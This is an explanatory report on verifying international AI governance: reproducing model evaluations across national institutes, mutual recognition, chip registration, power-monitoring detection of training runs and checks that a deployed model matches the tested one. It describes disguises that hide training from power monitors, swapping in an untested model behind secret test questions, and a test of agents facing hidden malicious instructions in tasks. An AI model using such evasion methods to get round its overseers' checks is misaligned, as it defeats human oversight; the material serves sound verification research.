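A national regulator can test only the models that its laws reach, even if it has the power to stop a release. A company can train a model in one country and sell it in all the others, or move its training to a country that requires no tests. If it publishes the weights anywhere, people can download them even in countries that would have refused the release. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, argue for similar reasons that national and regional rules need international coordination.

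Governments therefore need test results that are valid in more than one country, a way to find undeclared models, and proof that the model in use is the one that passed.

### Getting the same result twice

Nine countries and the EU already compare their testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China is not a member. The group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in late 2025, when Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented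 the change as a return to the science of measurement.

The network's first joint test showed how easily honest testers can disagree. American, British and Singaporean staff gave the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, the same primary-school maths problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that the Americans found 96.4% of the answers correct, and the Singaporeans 89.9%. If a law had set a pass mark of 92%, the model would have passed in the United States but failed in Singapore. The American margin of error was only half a percentage point, but it covered chance, not differences in procedure. The teams then shared their code and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and had extracted its final answers differently. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

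In a second test, on reading comprehension, scores ranged from 73.3 in Britain to 82.7 in the United States, although no team had made a mistake. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions. Regulators who want to know the most a model can do should prefer the higher score and ask whether another team could have raised it further.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder exercise with AI agents. The United States did not take part, although the cyber tests used software from CAISI. Three teams ran two open models on hacking puzzles with the same basic settings, then changed one setting at a time. The choice of puzzles affected the success rate most. Changing the instructions made no significant difference, while making the output more random made one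 of the two models perform worse. On about half of one set of 79 puzzles, each model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so two institutes that each ran one of these puzzles once could easily report opposite results. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Some of these findings will become outdated. Extra computing beyond a million tokens brought little benefit at first, but if an international standard had fixed the test budget at that level, tests would have missed what GPT-6.2 Astra later did on AISI's hardest network.

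The exercise also tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information in nine languages. The testers had to agree on what counted as a pass. For example, if an innocent task contained a hidden malicious instruction, an agent that refused the whole task failed, because it should have done the innocent part. Two other models graded the agents' behaviour, and people checked the grades. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026), the automated grades were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A country that mainly speaks one of these languages has good reason to check foreign results itself.

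But few members get much practice running the models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* finds that the lead institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools in every exercise. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office also ran some tests of their own. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation but did not run the models. A government that has never run a test will struggle to judge whether a foreign institute ran one well.

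The network published its first guidance, *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), in July 2026. It says testers should always score answers the same way but may prompt models differently when they want each one's best performance. This rule would have explained the reading-comprehension gap without treating either team as wrong. However, the guidance covers only automatically graded tests and leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, studies of how much models help human attackers, and the interpretation of results. These matter most in deciding whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release. The members plan to cover agents next.

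### Accepting another country's test

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another country's test results as its own. Without it, every regulator would have to test every model. Under the earlier assumptions, 20 full evaluations a year require 48 evaluators. Ten regulators that each did all 20 would need 480 evaluators, probably more than the number of full-time independent evaluators in the world. If they shared the work and had a second team repeat five of the evaluations, they would need 60 in total.

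In a precedent from medicine, the United States and the EU agreed in 2017 to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. The American regulator still assessed each EU country's inspectors separately, and did not finish until July 2019. AI regulators would need similar checks, because otherwise a developer could have its model tested by the most lenient institute in the group and use the result everywhere.

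Countries can accept another country's test result without adopting its decision about the model. Suppose a British team finds that a model can take over a small company's network. Singapore might allow the model for vetted users while the EU refuses it altogether, and neither would need to repeat the test. This makes an agreement on testing easier to reach, because governments don't first have to agree on how much danger to tolerate.

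However, they cannot sensibly accept a result whose method is secret. The American framework of August 2026 remains unpublished, so a foreign regulator told that a model had passed would have to trust the US government. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that the institutes agree others should be able to repeat a test, but have not agreed on what to withhold when the details would help an attacker. One solution is for institutes to show each other the full method in confidence and publish a shorter version.

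Mutual recognition also requires each member to share its access to models. In September 2026, when the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from Britain's institute, no agreement obliged the United States to provide its own test results instead. A treaty could require any government that reserves the first test for itself to share the results.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organisation that would certify countries whose regulation met an international standard. Under the proposal, countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified places.

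Several international bodies already check governments in this way. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) cites the UN's civil aviation and maritime agencies and the Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering. These bodies monitor whether governments adopt good rules and sometimes whether they enforce them.

Aviation shows how a trade penalty can support such checks. The US Federal Aviation Administration itself assesses foreign regulators against the UN agency's standards. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico, whose airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. Mexico regained the higher rating in September 2023. The penalty probably worked because it fell on companies that wanted their government to improve.

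An AI import ban would be harder to apply. Customs officers can tell where an aircraft is registered, but not whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump. The ban would work better on AI services, since a regulator could forbid local companies to buy access to a model run from an uncertified country. It would have little effect on a developer that gives its weights away. Certifying countries would also lose the most by using the ban against the United States, since many of them depend on it for AI.

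### How many chips a secret project needs

Certification covers only the models a government knows about. A company might hide a model from its regulator, or a government might hide one from everybody else, as Iraq hid its enrichment plants. The chips are the best physical evidence of a hidden model.

In the earlier example, a developer needed about 32,000 chips to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days, if each chip could perform 10^15 operations a second and 40% of that capacity went to useful work. But better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could reach the same capability a year later with about 5,400 chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses an older estimate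 of threefold a year.

| Years from now | Chips needed if efficiency triples each year | Chips needed if it grows sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 10,700 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 890 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 150 |

Small sites are hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, roughly the power used by 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are about as fast as the chip in this example. Analysts look mainly for cooling equipment, and a smaller data centre starts to resemble an ordinary building. On the sixfold estimate, a project that satellites could find today would drop below the limit within a year.

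*How to Catch a GPU* divides verification into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, preventing new chips from being diverted, and finding hidden ones. It concludes that finding hidden chips is the first of these to become impossible as the number needed for a dangerous project falls. This is a strong argument for registering chips early, while such a project still needs thousands of them.

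### Registering and counting chips

A register could cover the few factories that make the most advanced chips, as well as their suppliers. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could therefore track nearly every new chip from manufacture to installation.

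Existing chips are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI has located the data centres holding about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming the owner. About 3.4 million remain, some belonging to small known companies and some to unidentified owners. The 32,000 chips in the example would be less than 1% of those. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources. Inspectors with legal powers should find more, but they would still need owners to declare their chips.

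Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to show whether anyone removes them. Later, chips could report their location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far the chip can be from each server. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. That could show that a chip had left a continent without revealing the building it was in. But the chip has to prove its identity with a secret key, and today's chips do not protect such keys well enough against a determined government.

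### Telling what the chips are doing

Most chips in a register will be doing permitted work, so inspectors also need to recognise training. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study had measured how often power monitoring raises false alarms about training. Researchers have since measured the false-alarm rate in two ways.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 open models, or did one of 25 other things, such as sitting idle. Software then told training, running a model and other work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training stands out because the chip regularly updates the model's weights, which it never does when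 only running the model. The inspector would own the probe, so the operator could not falsify its readings the way it could falsify the chip's own power figures.

They also tried four ways of disguising training, testing the detector on each one after preparing it with the others. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model, but an additional rule raised that to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%. These results are encouraging, but they come from one chip, and an inspectorate would have to attach probes inside the data centre and probably keep staff there.

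A meter on the whole building would be much less intrusive. In large training runs, thousands of chips repeat the same steps together, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this rhythm and built software to track it as it drifts. Using two meter readings a second, the software found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one of eight disguises defeated it. At its strongest, that disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the software still caught at least 87% of these runs over a full day.

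In small experiments, that disguise also required 93–267% more computing to produce an equally good model. If the same increase applied to frontier models, a cheat would need 62,000 to 118,000 chips instead of 32,000, and a larger project is easier to find by other means.

The daily test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. An inspectorate that ran it every day on 500 honest data centres would get a false alarm about every two days, which a small team could investigate. But the method has not yet been tried in a real data centre, where many customers may be doing different things at once. A meter also cannot identify the model, and inspectors have to know about a building before they can meter it.

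### Proving what the chips computed

Inspectors could check a developer's training records. The developer would save copies of a model at intervals during training, along with the data and code used between them. Inspectors would choose one interval at random, repeat the calculation on computers that both sides trust, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. They would need to repeat only a small part of the training, because a developer that had falsified many intervals would probably be caught.

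They would then subtract the confirmed work from everything the chips could have done. A data centre with 50,000 of the chips in the example could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the records account for 95% of that, the remaining 5% is about 7.8 × 10^24, far too little for a run of 10^26. But a developer that controlled 13 such data centres could combine the remaining 5% from each and reach 10^26. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart regard training spread over many sites as one of the main difficulties.

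Baker and colleagues describe three ways to produce or check such records. Security features inside the chips could log what they run, devices on the network cables could record the data that chips exchange, and sensors such as power meters could provide measurements to compare with the declared work. Each method could in principle verify an agreement alone, so if all three were used, anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat them all. Features inside the chips would reveal the most but may require replacing old chips, while devices outside them could work with existing hardware.

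Estimates of when this equipment could be ready differ widely. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of secure attachment in less than two years and fit it to existing chips, whereas the estimate given earlier for treaty hardware was at least six to eight years. Chinese and American engineers would both have to trust the device, which requires more than a working prototype, so the longer estimate is safer for planning a treaty.

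### Insiders and intelligence agencies

Baker and colleagues' other three methods rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies. All three are available now and can reveal a secret model even if the inspectors' equipment misses the chips.

The chance that an insider reports a secret project depends on how many people know about it. Suppose each person on the project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 people, there is an 87% chance that someone reports it that year. With 20, the chance is only 18%. A government would choose loyal staff and threaten their families, so the true chances could be much lower. As AI agents take over more of the research, a secret project may need fewer people, which would make a report even less likely.

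Intelligence agencies may be convinced that a rival is cheating but be unable to show how they know, and other governments, which remember the false claims about Iraq's weapons, may not believe them. An inspectorate could use an agency's tip to choose which building to visit and then rely on what its own staff find there.

The table shows how ready each method is in December 2026.

| Method | Readiness | Main limit |
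|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Usable now | Owners have to declare the site and admit inspectors |
| Satellite searches | Usable now | Unreliable below about 10 megawatts |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Usable now | Unknown chance of success |
| Power monitoring | Tested on one chip and in simulation | Needs trials in working data centres |
| Location reports from chips | Needs more secure chips | A stolen key could give a false location |
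| Repeating part of a declared training run | Needs computers that both sides trust | Leaves some work unexplained |
| Records from chips or network devices | Needs research and hostile testing | Rivals may suspect a hidden back door |

None of these methods can find a finished model on a few ordinary computers. They work best during training, so an inspectorate that starts late will have to trust declarations about every model that already exists.

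### Is the model in use the one that passed?

A dishonest developer could submit a weak model for testing and sell a stronger one. The simplest protection is a digital fingerprint, a short code that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing even one weight changes the code. Evaluators would record the fingerprint of the model they tested, and for an open-weight model, anyone could download the published file and check that its fingerprint matches.

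Customers of an online service never see the model's file. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model in a protected part of the chip that can confirm which code and weights are in use, both during the test and afterwards. Nvidia's chips already offer a version of this, but it may not withstand tampering by a government that controls the building where the chips are kept.

Evaluators could also check from outside whether customers are getting the approved model. They would save the model's answers during the official test, then ask the same questions later through an ordinary customer account. If a substitute answered 5% of questions differently, the chance of seeing at least one difference in 100 questions would be over 99%. Copies of the approved model can also give slightly different answers on different hardware, so evaluators would need to measure this variation first. They would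 also have to keep the questions secret, or the developer could send them to the approved model and everything else to the substitute.

Some changes are legitimate. Companies often compress a model by rounding its weights so that it costs less to run. This changes the fingerprint and may slightly change the model's abilities. The regulator could approve several versions of one model after brief extra tests. It would also have to record the filters, tools and standing instructions, since changing these can make a product more dangerous even if the weights stay the same.

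The checks would have to continue while the model was in use. If weights leave the developer's servers, nobody can be sure how many copies are running or what people have added to them. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose strong security to keep the weights in known data centres, which inspectors could monitor. That would suit hosted models but would rule out publishing weights.

### A club of willing countries

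A club could start soonest, because its members need nobody else's permission. The 21 countries that called for mandatory testing in September 2026 could adopt common tests, recognise one another's results and bar untested models from their markets. Several already belong to the network of institutes. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would give a club more power by denying advanced chips to outsiders, but it would need the cooperation of the United States and the other countries that control the supply chain.

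A club without the United States and China could check products well by requiring tests before its citizens could buy access to a model, but it would be poor at finding secret projects because it could not count the chips in Texas or Guizhou. Its members would also have to be willing to go without some of the best models if the developers refused testing.

### An agreement between the United States and China

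An agreement between just the US and China would cover most frontier development. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes talks that might lead to one, though they are still far from inspections. The same newsletter reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Since two American companies could not quite agree to that, the US government should expect a long negotiation with China over testing unreleased models.

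The strictest detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Under its draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that would eventually include almost every country. The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American states' threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers would have to report the code, data and expected amount of computing for these runs, and American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to agree before training began.

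The treaty would forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored building. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips could pass 10^22 operations in 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10^24. A small group could therefore avoid the approval process but not easily break the ban. Better algorithms would weaken this rule, so the treaty would also restrict research that makes AI more capable and check on the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do it.

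The draft's main argument is that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so governments should stop training well before that point instead of testing afterwards. Passing a test is weak evidence that a model is safe, which gives this argument some force. But the limit is low enough to forbid training a model with as much computation as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The drafters admit other drawbacks. The treaty would give up useful AI and the American lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections, hurt industry and financial markets, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative could end in human extinction. Someone who puts that risk much lower would reasonably reject the treaty. The drafters also concede that the political will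 for it does not exist.

A less drastic bilateral agreement could include the joint inspections without the ban. Each country might count the other's chips and confirm that the other had tested its largest models, without seeing those models. Third countries would benefit but have no say, and the two leading countries could use the same system to keep everyone else from catching up.

### An agency for everyone

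A universal agency would give smaller countries a vote and offer everyone the same rules, but it would probably take the longest of the three designs to create. In Belfield's version, it would monitor national regulators and might later inspect data centres. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways outsiders can verify and independently audit. Any of the three designs could use such constraints, but only a universal agency could have auditors who answered to more than one bloc.

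| Design | Main strength | What it could check first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club | Can start without the largest powers | Models sold in members' markets | Cannot inspect chips or developers in countries that stay out |
| US–China agreement | Covers most frontier developers | Large data centres in both countries | Excludes others and ends if either side leaves |
| Universal agency | Gives every country a voice | Whether national regulators meet a common standard | Slow to negotiate and easy to dilute |

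The Lowy Institute wants countries without frontier laboratories to help verify an AI agreement, and it sees a precedent in the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests. The original negotiations required consensus, which let a single state block the text, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly. Australia now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country.

After thirty years, the test-ban treaty has still not taken effect, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Yet its monitoring stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Neutral countries can therefore build and run a verification system before the great powers accept its rules, but only if they can collect the evidence from a distance. Earthquake sensors in Australia can detect an explosion in Korea, but nobody can meter a Chinese data centre from abroad.

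The Lowy Institute acknowledges that Australia, as an American ally, is not entirely neutral either. Australia's AI Safety Institute has A$29.9 million over four years and no explicit role in verification. The Lowy Institute wants the government to fund a dedicated research programme and test power monitoring in some of the country's 160 data centres, with their owners' consent. That would be useful whichever design governments choose, because the published results so far come from one chip and a simulation.
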